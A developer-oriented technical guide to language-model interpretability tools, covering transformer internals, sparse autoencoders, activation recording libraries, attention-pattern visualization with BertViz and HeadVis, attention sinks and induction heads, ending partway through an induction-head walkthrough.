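# Interpretability tools for developers: inspecting attention, tracing training data and generating explanations in words

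## What the tools measure and what access they need

Interpretability tools help developers find out why a language model produced a particular output. Developers write the procedure that trains a model, but that procedure sets the model's parameters automatically, and current systems have billions of them. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a widening gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. Testing outputs does not close the gap, because two models can give the same answers through different computations, one of which may be a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs.

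Developers can use three kinds of tools to examine more than a model's output. Attention tools show which parts of a prompt the model drew on. Data-tracing tools link an output to documents in the training set. Explanation generators describe in words what some of the model's internal numbers represent. These tools grew out of separate lines of research. Researchers began applying influence functions, which estimate the effect of a training example, to neural networks in 2017. Plots of attention became common around 2019. By mid-2024, researchers could use sparse autoencoders (explained later in this section) to extract concepts from models with billions of parameters.

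### One prompt through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the open-source library TransformerLens, works through an example on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by present standards. The prompt begins "After John and Mary went to the store" and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", which a competent reader would complete with "Mary".

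A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This prompt has 16 tokens, and the library adds a start-of-text marker at the front, for a total of 17. Every word here is a single token, including its leading space, but rarer words split into several.

The model then looks up each token in a table and gets a list of 768 numbers, the embedding. That list is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running activation that each layer reads from and adds to. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each one does the same thing:

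stream after the layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares the residual stream to a shared memory because each layer adds to what is there instead of replacing it. The final value is therefore a sum, so a developer can separate out what each layer added.

Attention heads are the parts that move information between tokens. GPT-2 small has 12 per layer, 144 in all. A head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for that token and every earlier one. The better a token's key matches the query, the larger the weight on that token. The head scales the weights to add up to 1, mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result to the current token's stream. The table of weights is the head's attention pattern. In the tutorial, the heads that did most to favour " Mary"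 over " John" were reading from " Mary" when the model reached the final " to". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that comes after the heads and works on each token separately.

After the last layer, the model uses the final token's stream to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these logits into probabilities. " Mary" got a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70.07%, followed by " the" with 4.67% and " John" with 4.54%. The relative probabilities of two tokens depend only on the difference between their logits. The logit for " Mary" is 2.74 higher than the one for " John", which makes " Mary" about 15 times as probable.

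Training uses text in which the next token is already known. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. Here, the loss would be about 0.36 if the text continued with " Mary" and about 3.09 if it continued with " John". The gradient lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Training adjusts all the parameters by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this on more text. After training, developers can also compute gradients with respect to the input or an activation, as several of the tools do.

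The vocabulary above still applies to newer models, though some details differ. In Llama 3, for example, groups of heads share keys and values, and DeepSeek-V3 replaces most single MLPs with many smaller ones and uses a few at a time.

### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. The residual stream alone gives 204 of these lists for the short prompt above (17 tokens times 12 layers), or about 157,000 numbers, none of them labeled.

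Reading a model's activations one number at a time rarely works. In the residual stream, nothing in the computation makes one coordinate more meaningful than any other direction. The computation does single out individual neurons in the MLPs, but Barez and colleagues report that many of them respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in activation space that tends to stand for one concept, and the dot product of a token's activation with that direction gives the feature's strength at that token. Barez and colleagues also require that turning the feature up or down change the model's behaviour with respect to the concept. A direction that meets this requirement may still be one of several places where the model holds the concept. For example, researchers have found a single direction that makes a model more or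 less likely to refuse requests, but other structures for refusal may still be undiscovered. Some concepts do not form straight directions, so treating features as directions is an approximation that holds in many cases.

The usual way to find features is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small two-layer network. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder has one direction for each entry in the list and rebuilds the activation as a sum of these directions, each weighted by its entry. The SAE is trained to keep both the rebuilding error and the number of non-zero entries small. Training doesn't specify which concepts to find, and the features are labelled afterwards. The list is longer than the activation because, on a common hypothesis called superposition, models pack more features into an activation than it has numbers.

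An SAE's reliability depends partly on how much information it loses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that put an SAE with 16 million entries inside GPT-4, so the model had to run on the rebuilt activations. GPT-4's loss rose to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The text used to train the SAE also matters. SAEs trained on general web-style text mostly had no good entry for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts had one. A concept missing from an SAE may therefore still be present in the model. Sharkey and colleagues prefer "latent" for what an SAE finds because "feature" has too many meanings, but "feature" is more common in developers' tools.

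### Three questions about an output

A developer who wants to explain an output can ask three things:

- Which tokens did the model read from? The tool takes a prompt and returns attention patterns, or an input attribution, which is a score for how much each input token contributed to the output.
- Which training examples shaped this output? The tool takes the prompt, the output and the training set, and returns a list of documents, usually ranked.
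- What does the model represent at this point, said in words? The tool takes an activation or a feature and returns a phrase or a few sentences.

The tools can give very different answers about the same prompt, and all of them could be correct. For the milk prompt, an attention pattern points to " Mary". A data-tracing tool might return ordinary sentences about people handing things over. A generated description of the last activation might mention a woman's name or a person about to receive something.

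### Matches, estimates and measured effects

Within each family, some tools give much stronger evidence than others. Correlations and matches are weak evidence because they show only that two things occur together. OLMoTrace searches trillions of tokens of training text for stretches of a model's output that appear there word for word. In an example from Barez and colleagues, the output is a short biography of Celine Dion, and one of the matches is "Her career took off when she won the 1988". The match shows that this wording was in the training data, but the model might well have written the same words without the matching document, since facts about a famous singer appear in many places. Attention weights are also weak evidence because they show where a head read from, but not whether the answer depended on it.

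An estimate predicts how much the output would change if something else changed, without making the change. Estimates are usually computed from gradients. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a library in which gradient-based methods score each input word by how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in it. This typically takes 5 to 20 gradient computations, which run in seconds. Influence scores are similar estimates for training examples. Because gradients describe the effect of very small changes, the estimates may be inaccurate for large ones, such as deleting a word or a document. A developer can check this by making some of the changes and seeing whether the estimates rank their effects correctly.

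Actually making the change measures its effect. The TransformerLens tutorial does this with four pairs of prompts, where the prompts in a pair differ only in which of two people is the giver. It computes the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which averages 3.55. Swapping the giver changes the average to −3.55 by construction, because the swapped prompts are the same eight scored against the opposite answers. The tutorial then runs the swapped prompts again and overwrites the residual stream, at one layer and one token, with the values recorded from the original prompts. In the early layers, overwriting the stream at the giver's name restores almost all of the original difference. In later layers, overwriting it at the final " to" does. The information that determines the answer therefore starts at the giver's name and moves to the last token around layers 7 and 8.

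That is strong evidence about where the information sits for those prompts and that swap, but it doesn't show how the parts connect. Removing a part can also have little effect simply because the model has another route to the same answer. The equivalent experiment for training data is to remove documents from the training set, retrain the model and compare the results.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

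An explanation can convince its reader and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg gave the standard definitions of plausibility and faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They give the example of tools that learn to write explanations from examples written by people. This training rewards text that sounds right but doesn't guarantee that the text is faithful to the model. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

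Suppose a tool explains why the model completes the milk prompt with " Mary" by saying that John is the giver and people do not hand milk to themselves. Most readers would accept that. But researchers at Redwood Research traced the behaviour in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads. According to the TransformerLens tutorial's summary, these heads find the names in the sentence, detect which one occurs twice and predict the other. On this evidence, the model relies on repetition, and the explanation about giving does not describe how it chose the name. Swapping the giver would not reveal the error, because both explanations predict " John" when Mary hands over the milk. A developer would need to try a prompt for which the two explanations predict different names, or intervene on the heads.

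*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on putting activations into words, generalizes this by requiring that a check on an explanation be one the explanation could have failed. One such check is to scramble the model's weights and run the explanation tool again. If the explanation comes out the same, it doesn't depend on what the model's weights encode. The paper also follows Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which fits the Redwood result. "Predict the name that occurs once" only roughly summarizes 26 heads with seven different roles, but it is much closer to the computation than the explanation about giving.

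Highlighted words can mislead in the same way as sentences. Poché and colleagues describe a scenario in which a developer debugs a model that sorts text by emotion. The attribution tool highlights sensible-looking words, yet the model keeps making mistakes. The cause is that two data sources numbered the emotion labels differently, which the highlighted words could not have revealed.

### Levels of access

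The tools a developer can use depend on how much of the model they can inspect. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares querying a model to crash-testing a car, and having its weights to both crash-testing the car and inspecting every component. Casper and colleagues, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), treat access to training data and documentation as a separate category, which they call "outside-the-box" access. This distinction matters because many companies publish a model's weights but keep its training data private.

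| Access | What a developer can do | Strongest evidence this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Text API only | Change the prompt and compare answers; ask the model to explain itself | Measured effect of a change to the prompt |
| Open weights | Also read attention patterns, activations and gradients; train or download SAEs; describe activations in words; overwrite activations | Measured effect of a change inside the model |
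| Weights and training data | Also search the training text for matches; estimate the influence of training examples | Estimated effect of a training example |
| Ability to retrain | Also remove or reweight examples and train again | Measured effect of a training example |

The text API row covers interventions on the prompt, such as removing a word and rerunning it, which work on any model. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the output tokens, which let a developer detect shifts too small to change the answer. However, an API user cannot check a model's account of itself against its activations.

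With open weights, developers can use most of the attention and explanation tools. Software is no longer a serious obstacle, since version 3.0 of TransformerLens supports more than 9,000 models. A company can also give outsiders what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, which lets them run any analysis they like on its model but not copy the parameters.

Tracing an output to its training data is difficult with the weights alone. A developer can use gradients to score any document, including one found on the web, but without the training set cannot know whether the model ever trained on it, so the score doesn't show where the output came from. Fine-tuning an open-weight model on the document measures the effect of adding the text to a finished model, not the effect of leaving it out of the original training.

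Measuring a training document's effect by leaving it out from the start requires training the model again, and measuring many documents separately requires a new run for each. This is practical for small models, but for large ones developers mostly have to rely on estimates.

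## Recording a model's internal values

A model discards most of its activations once later layers have used them, so a developer has to save copies while it runs. The developer can do this after the output has been generated, by running the model again on the prompt and output together and recording every token in one pass. Because each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, this reproduces the original values, apart from small rounding differences, as long as the tokens and weights are the same.

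### Hooks

Most recording tools rely on hooks, which are functions that a developer attaches to a model's modules. PyTorch, the library that most open-weight language models run on, builds a model from nested modules. Each layer is a module that contains smaller modules for the attention heads and the MLP. PyTorch's reference page *register_module_forward_hook* describes the usual kind of hook, which PyTorch calls with the module's input and output each time the module finishes computing. The hook can save a copy of the output or return a changed version for the rest of the model to use, so developers can use hooks for both recording and interventions.

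Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, describe two drawbacks of hooks. A hook can access only a module's inputs and outputs, so it misses values computed partway through. Hooks also slow the model down, because serving software often compiles a model into a fixed sequence of GPU operations, and a hook written in Python breaks up that sequence. Seven PyTorch hooks per layer added an overhead of 34% to 60%.

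### Choosing the software

The simplest option is in Hugging Face's Transformers library, the standard source of code for open-weight models. A developer sets `output_hidden_states` or `output_attentions` to true, and the model returns its residual stream or attention patterns along with its normal output. These settings don't return queries, keys or MLP outputs. When Yu and colleagues used them while generating text for 64 prompts at a time, the GPU ran out of memory because the recorded values stayed there until the batch had finished.

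TransformerLens can record values at many more points in a model. Its `run_with_cache` function returns the logits and a dictionary of named activations. Earlier versions reimplemented every model inside the library, so any difference from the original could be a bug. The new version wraps the original Hugging Face model and attaches hooks with uniform names (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*).

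With nnsight, a developer writes ordinary Python inside a "trace" block as though the internal values already existed, and the library runs each line when the model reaches that point. The library can also read values from inside a module and compute gradients. Layer names differ between models, so *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) provides a thin wrapper that gives them the same names across more than 50 model variants.

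Two newer tools are designed for speed. Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability tools, released interp-engine in August 2026. The engine normally runs on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. DMI-Lib, which Yu and colleagues released in May 2026, replaces the Python hook with a GPU operation that copies each value into a reserved buffer. A separate process moves the buffer's contents to ordinary memory while the model keeps running.

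| Tool | Models | What it records | Upkeep in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face output options | Most language models in Transformers | Residual stream, attention patterns, logits | Frequent releases, most recently in late October |
| TransformerLens | 48 architectures at the 3.0 release | Named points throughout the model | Version 3.0 in April; new main maintainer since February |
| nnsight | Any PyTorch model | Any internal value, plus gradients | Version 0.8.4 in November |
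| interp-engine | More than 50 validated models | 34 standard points | First version in August |
| DMI-Lib | Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 families | Any value in the model's PyTorch code | Research preview; its interface may change |

According to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, the next major version will remove the old way of loading models, so users will need to update older code. DMI's roadmap lists steering (changing activations as the model runs) as future work, so for now the tool is mainly for recording.

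Recording tools differ greatly in speed. With seven recording points per layer, Yu and colleagues measured overheads of 0.4% to 6.8% for DMI-Lib and 54% to 71% for nnsight. Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing: interp-engine* that interp-engine finished one analysis of DeepSeek V4 Flash about seven times faster than Transformers, with the same outputs. *vLLM-Lens*, an April 2026 post, reports that its plugin, which records only the residual stream, was 8.1 times faster than Transformers and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens in a test on a 30-billion-parameter model.

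Some of these comparisons are already out of date. The plugin was 10.6 times faster than nnsight 0.6.3, but a development version of nnsight roughly matched it on a single GPU. Yu and colleagues found that vLLM Hook, an IBM plugin, made users wait 10 to 15 times longer for the first token. Ko, Fang and colleagues have since released a version that records without breaking up the compiled sequence (*vLLM Hook v1*, 2026).

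For a few prompts on a small model, even a tenfold slowdown may add only seconds, so TransformerLens or nnsight is usually the better choice. Speed matters for thousands of prompts, or for a model too large for one machine. vLLM-Lens's developers used it on 16 H100 GPUs to run three lie-detection classifiers on the activations of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, and processed all 371 test samples in less than four and a half minutes.

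### Why attention patterns need a slower mode

Fast attention code never stores the attention pattern, so a hook has nothing to copy. *FlashAttention* (2022) starts from the ordinary method, which has three steps. The GPU multiplies queries by keys and writes the table of scores to its main memory. It then reads the scores back, applies softmax and writes the table of weights. Finally, it reads the weights back and uses them to mix the values. For N tokens, each table has N² entries per head, and moving them in and out of memory takes longer than the arithmetic.

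FlashAttention fuses the three steps into one GPU program. If a token has score sⱼ for each token j that it can read from, and m is the highest of these scores, the head's output is:

output = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − m) vⱼ ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − m)

The program can build up both sums one block at a time. It loads a block of keys and values into the chip's small, fast memory, adds that block's contribution to each sum, and moves on to the next. As *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) describes, it keeps only running statistics, such as the highest score so far. If a later block has a higher score, the program rescales the earlier sums. It divides by the second sum at the end, so it never builds a table of the final attention weights.

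The result is mathematically the same as ordinary attention. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports a speedup of two to three times, with memory use that grows in proportion to N instead of N².

To get the pattern, a developer has to switch to "eager" mode, Hugging Face's name for the ordinary three-step method. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* says a developer can set `attn_implementation="eager"` when loading the model or call `set_attn_implementation` on a model that is already loaded. With the second method, a developer can generate text in the fast mode and switch to eager only for the recording. Plotting tools such as BertViz and HeadVis can then display the patterns.

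Developers can also keep the fast mode, save the queries and keys, and later calculate only the attention weights they need, as Ko and colleagues do in vLLM Hook. Their example settings for an 8-billion-parameter Granite model select 41 heads and save the query for the last token only. This is enough to measure how much the model attends to its original instructions, which the plugin uses to detect prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that a model processes). The method works only if the saved queries and keys already include the position information that the model adds before comparing them.

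### Memory use and what to keep

The memory needed to store every attention pattern is:

layers × heads per layer × tokens² × bytes per weight

Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, has 28 layers with 16 attention heads each. Storing all its attention weights at 2 bytes each takes 28 × 16 × 17² × 2 = 258,944 bytes, or about 0.26 MB, for a 17-token prompt. An 8,192-token prompt takes about 60 GB, three quarters of the memory of an 80 GB H100. Almost half of that would be zeros, because tokens can't attend to later ones.

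Few analyses need all of it. These are the sizes for the same 8,192-token prompt:

| What the developer keeps | Size |
|---|---|
| All layers, heads and tokens | 60 GB |
| One layer, all heads | 2.1 GB |
| One head | 134 MB |
| All heads, last token only | 7.3 MB |

The last option is often sufficient for studying a single output token, since it shows which positions every head attended to when the model predicted that token. It leaves out how information moved between earlier tokens.

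Selecting which attention weights to keep lowers peak memory only if it happens during the run, because `output_attentions` returns every layer. A hook can keep the required part and discard the rest. Eager mode still holds one layer's full table at a time, at least 2.1 GB here, so for very long prompts it is better to save queries and keys.

Recording less also saves time, because the connection between the GPU and ordinary memory has limited bandwidth. Even DMI-Lib's overhead rose from between 0.4% and 16.9% with smaller selections to between 575% and 726% when Yu and colleagues recorded 325 points at once, including attention patterns. Developers who store gradients for data tracing, for example with the Bergson library, also have to plan for storage.

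### Layers with no attention matrix

Some recent models are hybrids, which replace part of their softmax attention with linear attention or another recurrent design. These layers keep a running summary of the text, called a state, whose size doesn't depend on the number of tokens. In the simplest form of linear attention, the layer updates its state S at each token t and then reads from it with the query:

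Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

outputₜ = Sₜqₜ

Switching to eager mode doesn't help here, because the layer has no softmax weights to store. But expanding the formula gives a weight for each earlier token j, the dot product of kⱼ and qₜ. These weights can be negative and need not add up to 1, so they aren't on the same scale as an attention pattern. In designs that fade or overwrite old information, the weights include further terms.

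Developers can still record the layer's input and output, and some tools record the state itself. For example, candle-mi has hook points for the state of RWKV, a recurrent model. Larson describes TransformerLens's support for hybrids and for Mamba, another recurrent design, as a rough proof of concept. Attention patterns from a hybrid are incomplete because they don't show any information that moved between tokens in the other layers.

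### Hosted access

Developers without a large enough GPU can record from a hosted copy of an open-weight model. *NNsight and NDIF* describes the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service that runs experiments on large models it has already loaded. A developer adds an API key and the setting `remote=True` to an nnsight trace, then NDIF runs the trace and returns the saved values. The documentation for nnsight's November 2026 release still includes this option.

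Neuronpedia offers an API and web tools for viewing and changing activations. Lin writes that interp-engine's speed let the site raise its usage limits, host larger models and accept longer inputs. The site was still active in October 2026, when a new research tool appeared on its blog.

Hosted tools remove the hardware problem but limit the choice of model. A developer who has fine-tuned a model needs activations from that version, because the hosted original may behave differently. The developer must also send prompts outside their own systems, which may rule out hosted tools for private data.

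### Checking a recording

A faulty recording often looks normal, so a useful first check before interpreting one is to print each token as text next to its position. Some tools add a start-of-text marker, which shifts every later position by one. The marker can also affect the attention patterns. mlxterp's *Attention Visualization Guide* shows a head in Llama 3.2 1B that puts nearly all its attention weight on the marker from almost every position.

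Software that serves a chat model wraps each message in a template that marks who is speaking, and it often adds a system prompt. If a developer runs the recording tool on the user's text alone, the activations come from an input that the deployed model never receives. The safest method is to log the token IDs from the serving system and give exactly those IDs to the recording tool. This also prevents the tool from adding a second start marker.

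The next step is to compare the recorded model's logits with those of the served model. They won't always match exactly. In Yu and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-0.6B, hooks at most points left the output bit-for-bit identical. Hooks on queries and keys changed it slightly at 16-bit precision, because saving those values forced the GPU to round them earlier than usual. Such small differences are harmless for most purposes. If one version predicts a token with high confidence and the other predicts a different token, the cause is more likely to be a wrong template, different weights or a bug.

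Two versions of a model can produce the same logits but different activations. By default, older versions of TransformerLens rearranged a model's weights in ways that kept its predictions the same but changed its internal values. According to TransformerLens's migration guide, version 3.0 leaves the weights unchanged unless the developer calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. An SAE trained on activations from one setting may give misleading features on activations from the other.

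Developers can also easily be off by one when choosing a layer. The list of hidden states described in Hugging Face's *Model outputs* normally starts with the embeddings, so a 28-layer model returns 29 entries. The entry at index 5 is the output of the fifth layer, which is layer 4 in most code because the numbering starts at zero. In many models, the last entry also includes a final normalization step. A developer can confirm the numbering by putting a hook on one layer and finding the entry that matches its output.

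Software updates can break working code. From version 4.54 of Transformers, layers in Qwen and Llama models returned their activations directly instead of inside a tuple (a fixed list of items). Code that took the first item of the tuple would now take the first prompt in the batch, with no error message. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many experiments. The nnterp library caught it on the first day because, whenever it loads a model, it checks that activations have the expected shape, attention weights add up to 1, and interventions change the output.

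A developer who writes a custom attention function should also check that no token puts any weight on later tokens. Hugging Face warns that, without a matching mask function, Transformers can silently drop this restriction. Each row of weights would still add up to 1, so checking the sums would not reveal the error.

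## Reading attention patterns

Each weight in an attention pattern comes from a short calculation. From the residual stream x of each token, an attention head computes a query q = WQ x, a key k = WK x and a value v = WV x. The matrices WQ, WK and WV are parameters of the head and stay the same for every token. The weight that token i puts on token j is:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ ÷ √d) ÷ Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ ÷ √d)

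Here, d is the number of entries in a query or key, and the sum covers every token that token i can read from. If three such tokens have scores (the numbers inside the exponentials) of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same weights because, as with logits, only the differences matter. A large weight therefore means that a token matched better than the others, though the match may still be poor.

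The head then mixes the values and multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, WO:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ WO WV xⱼ

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) separates an attention head's computation into two parts. The QK circuit (WQ and WK) determines which tokens the head attends to. The OV circuit (WO and WV) determines what the head copies from those tokens and how that changes the current token's residual stream. An attention pattern shows only the result of the QK circuit. In the milk prompt, a head that attends to " Mary" could raise or lower the logit for " Mary" and produce the same pattern either way.

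The split also causes some mistakes. Elhage and colleagues describe a head in a one-layer model that reads from "keep" when the current word is "in" or "at", which helps the model predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The information the head copies depends only on "keep", so it raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" after either preposition, making "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely too.

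### One prompt in BertViz

BertViz is an open-source plotting tool that runs in a notebook. A developer gives it the attention weights from a Hugging Face model and the tokens as text. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) demonstrates the tool's three views on BERT, a 2018 model in which tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. The input is the sentence pair "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat lay on the rug".

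The head view prints the tokens in two columns and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. Heavier lines mean larger attention weights, and each head has its own colour. For the cat sentences, one head mostly connects words within the same sentence, while another connects words across the two. A developer can select a single token, or show only the lines from the first sentence to the second.

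The model view shows every head at once in a grid of thumbnails, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. It helps developers decide which heads to open. Heads that connect the two input sentences have a cross-hatched shape, so a developer working on paraphrase detection can find them quickly.

The neuron view shows how the attention weights for one selected token are calculated. Its columns show the token's query, the key of every token it can read from, the products of their matching entries, the dot products and the final weights. Vig used it on a GPT-2 head whose weights decrease with distance. The queries were almost the same for every token except the first, so the weights largely didn't depend on what the words were. A few entries in the queries and keys produced most of the decrease.

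Attention patterns can also suggest where a bias comes from. GPT-2 small continued a story about a doctor and a nurse as if "She" were the nurse and "He" the doctor. Vig found a head in which "She" attends strongly to "nurse", while "He" attends more to "doctor". This makes the head worth testing further.

According to its documentation, *BertViz* is meant for short inputs and may be slow with long texts or large models. Long inputs can also disconnect a session on Colab, Google's hosted notebook service. Showing only a few layers helps with both problems. The head and model views work with most Hugging Face models, but the neuron view needs queries and keys, so it works only with the modified versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa included with the tool.

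### Attention sinks

In attention plots of most current language models, the heaviest lines go to the first token. Researchers call a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little information an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B goes to the start-of-text marker. BERT also has sinks, usually at the markers that open a text and separate its sentences, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

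A common explanation is that a head's weights have to add up to 1 even when no token is a good match. The head can put the spare weight on a token with a very small value vector, which keeps its output close to zero. Barbero and colleagues show this in a first-layer head of Gemma 7B. If the previous token is an apostrophe, which has the largest value vector in their example, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, the head attends to the start marker, which has the smallest value vector.

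Researchers disagree about what sinks are for. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two competing accounts: a sink is an empty position for heads with nothing to read, or it is where the model stores information for later. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep tokens from mixing too much. When they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through Gemma 7B's activations if they had also removed the start marker. This supports the first account, but does not rule out that some heads collect useful information from the first token.

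There are two simple ways to keep a sink from obscuring the rest of the attention pattern. One is to leave out the first token's column and rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to 1. The other, which Elhage and colleagues use, is to multiply each weight by the length of the value vector it applies to. For example, a weight of 0.80 on a value vector of length 0.1 gives 0.08, while a weight of 0.15 on one of length 2 gives 0.30. The token with the smaller weight now correctly stands out, because the head moves more information from it.

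A developer should make these corrections in the plot without changing the prompt, because models depend on their attention sinks. When a model keeps only recent tokens in memory, its predictions become far worse as soon as it drops the first few tokens, and keeping just the first four fixes the problem.

Some newer models have a gate that can shrink a head's output to nearly nothing, so the head doesn't need an attention sink. Their attention plots may look cleaner, but developers should also record the gate's values, because a head could put a large weight on a word and still add very little to the residual stream.

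### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Attention patterns are often more informative when compared than when viewed alone. *DeformAr* (Younes, 2025) uses BertViz in a tool for finding out why models that pick out names of people, places and organizations do worse in Arabic than in English. The tool shows a sentence's attention patterns from before and after fine-tuning side by side. It also calculates how similar each head's two patterns are, averaged over the test set.

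In both languages, layers 0 to 4 changed little and layers 8 to 11 changed most. Many English heads in the last three layers fell below a similarity of 0.8, but fewer Arabic heads did. Younes then examined the first test sentence in each language. In the last layer of the Arabic model, much of the attention between words moved to the end-of-sentence marker, a sink. In the English head that changed most, attention moved from the end marker to pieces of other words.

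This suggests that fine-tuning gave the English model more useful connections between words, but two sentences are too few to explain the gap between the languages. The comparison of whole test sets is more reliable, although it shows only how much each head changed. Younes also found that the heads' query, key and value matrices had barely changed. Queries and keys depend on the residual stream, so small changes in earlier layers can add up to a very different pattern in a later head. A changed pattern therefore doesn't necessarily mean that fine-tuning changed that head's weights much.

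Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026), in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, made a similar comparison with 1,000 pairs of search queries and relevant passages. Their model, RankLLaMA-7B, scores how relevant a passage is to a query. For each head, they measured the share of attention that went to a given kind of token pair, excluding attention to the first token.

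After fine-tuning, passage tokens in layers 8 to 22 put a larger share of their attention on the query. Attention between identical words generally fell, which is surprising for a search model because matching words are a classic sign of relevance. The layers where attention changed overlapped with those that mattered most for performance. Perlman and colleagues tested models that kept the fine-tuned MLPs but used fine-tuned attention in only six neighbouring layers. The best sets of six, within layers 10 to 18, still achieved more than half of the improvement in ranking. They describe the link between the new patterns and the better rankings as a correlation.

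### HeadVis: one head across a whole dataset

BertViz shows many attention heads on one prompt, while HeadVis, which Anthropic released in May 2026, shows one head on many texts. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built HeadVis because heads often behave differently on ordinary text than on the prompts researchers write to study them. An earlier tool, AttentionViz (2023), also covers many inputs, plotting their queries and keys together on one map for each head.

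A developer starts with a scatter plot of all the heads and chooses which measurements to put on its axes. Heads at the extremes are often the easiest to interpret. These are some of the main measurements and views:

| View | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Induction score | Average weight on the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token |
| Previous-token score | Average weight on the token just before the current one |
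| Entropy | How spread out the weights are: zero if one token gets everything, higher if many tokens share |
| Top examples | Texts from the dataset in which the head's weights are largest, with tokens coloured by weight |
| PCA | A map of the head's queries, keys or outputs for the token pairs where its output is largest |

Low entropy can be misleading, because a head that always attends to the first token also has low entropy unless the calculation leaves that token out. Anthropic's *headvis* code repository skips the first token when it finds a head's largest weights.

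Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of activations varies most, so a developer can plot the activations in two or three dimensions. Separate clusters suggest that the attention head has separate behaviours. Luger and colleagues use PCA to form hypotheses, not to test them, because the directions with the most variation may have little effect on the attention scores.

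### QK and OV attribution

HeadVis can also break down a single connection between two tokens into features. If each token's stream is roughly a sum of features, the score between token i and token j is roughly a sum over pairs of features:

score ≈ Σ (strength of feature u at i) × (strength of feature w at j) × (WQ u · WK w) ÷ √d

QK attribution lists the feature pairs that contribute most to a head's attention score, such as "the current token is 776" at token i and "the current token is 1" at token j. OV attribution does the same for the head's output, pairing features at the token the head reads from with features it adds to the current token.

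The results of QK attribution can be no better than the features it uses. Luger and colleagues used 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that works across several layers. QK attribution also explains the score for only one pair of tokens at a time, while the final attention weight depends on the other tokens' scores too. A head might attend to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind otherwise, and the attribution for a single pair would not reveal this rule.

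### The open release and the hosted version

The public version of HeadVis contains the interface and a detailed specification of the data it needs, but developers have to write most of the code that runs their own model. The repository includes outlines of two programs, one to collect attention patterns from a dataset and one to answer live requests, along with a suggestion to have Claude fill them in. QK and OV attribution also require a trained SAE or a similar tool.

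Luger and colleagues list two features of the internal version that they left out. One shows the head's attention on any text a user types in, although the repository has a stub where developers can add this themselves. The other ranks all the model's heads by how strongly they connect a given pair of tokens. Anthropic does not maintain the repository or accept contributions to it.

Developers can inspect attention in many open-weight models without setting anything up. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced in June that Neuronpedia hosts HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 attention heads from 37 models. Its Head Finder lists the heads with the highest scores on a chosen measurement. Each head has its own link, and developers can download the underlying data. The examples all come from the Pile, a public collection of text, so they may not include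 the kind of input a developer's product receives.

### An induction head, step by step

Induction heads continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", which an induction head would continue with "sat on the mat". It works together with a head in an earlier layer:

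1. At the first " sat", the earlier head reads from the previous token and adds information about " cat" to the stream.
2. At the second " cat", the induction head computes a query that matches tokens that came after " cat".
3. The key at " sat" includes the information from step 1, so " sat" gets a large weight.
4. The OV circuit copies " sat", which raises its logit as the next token.

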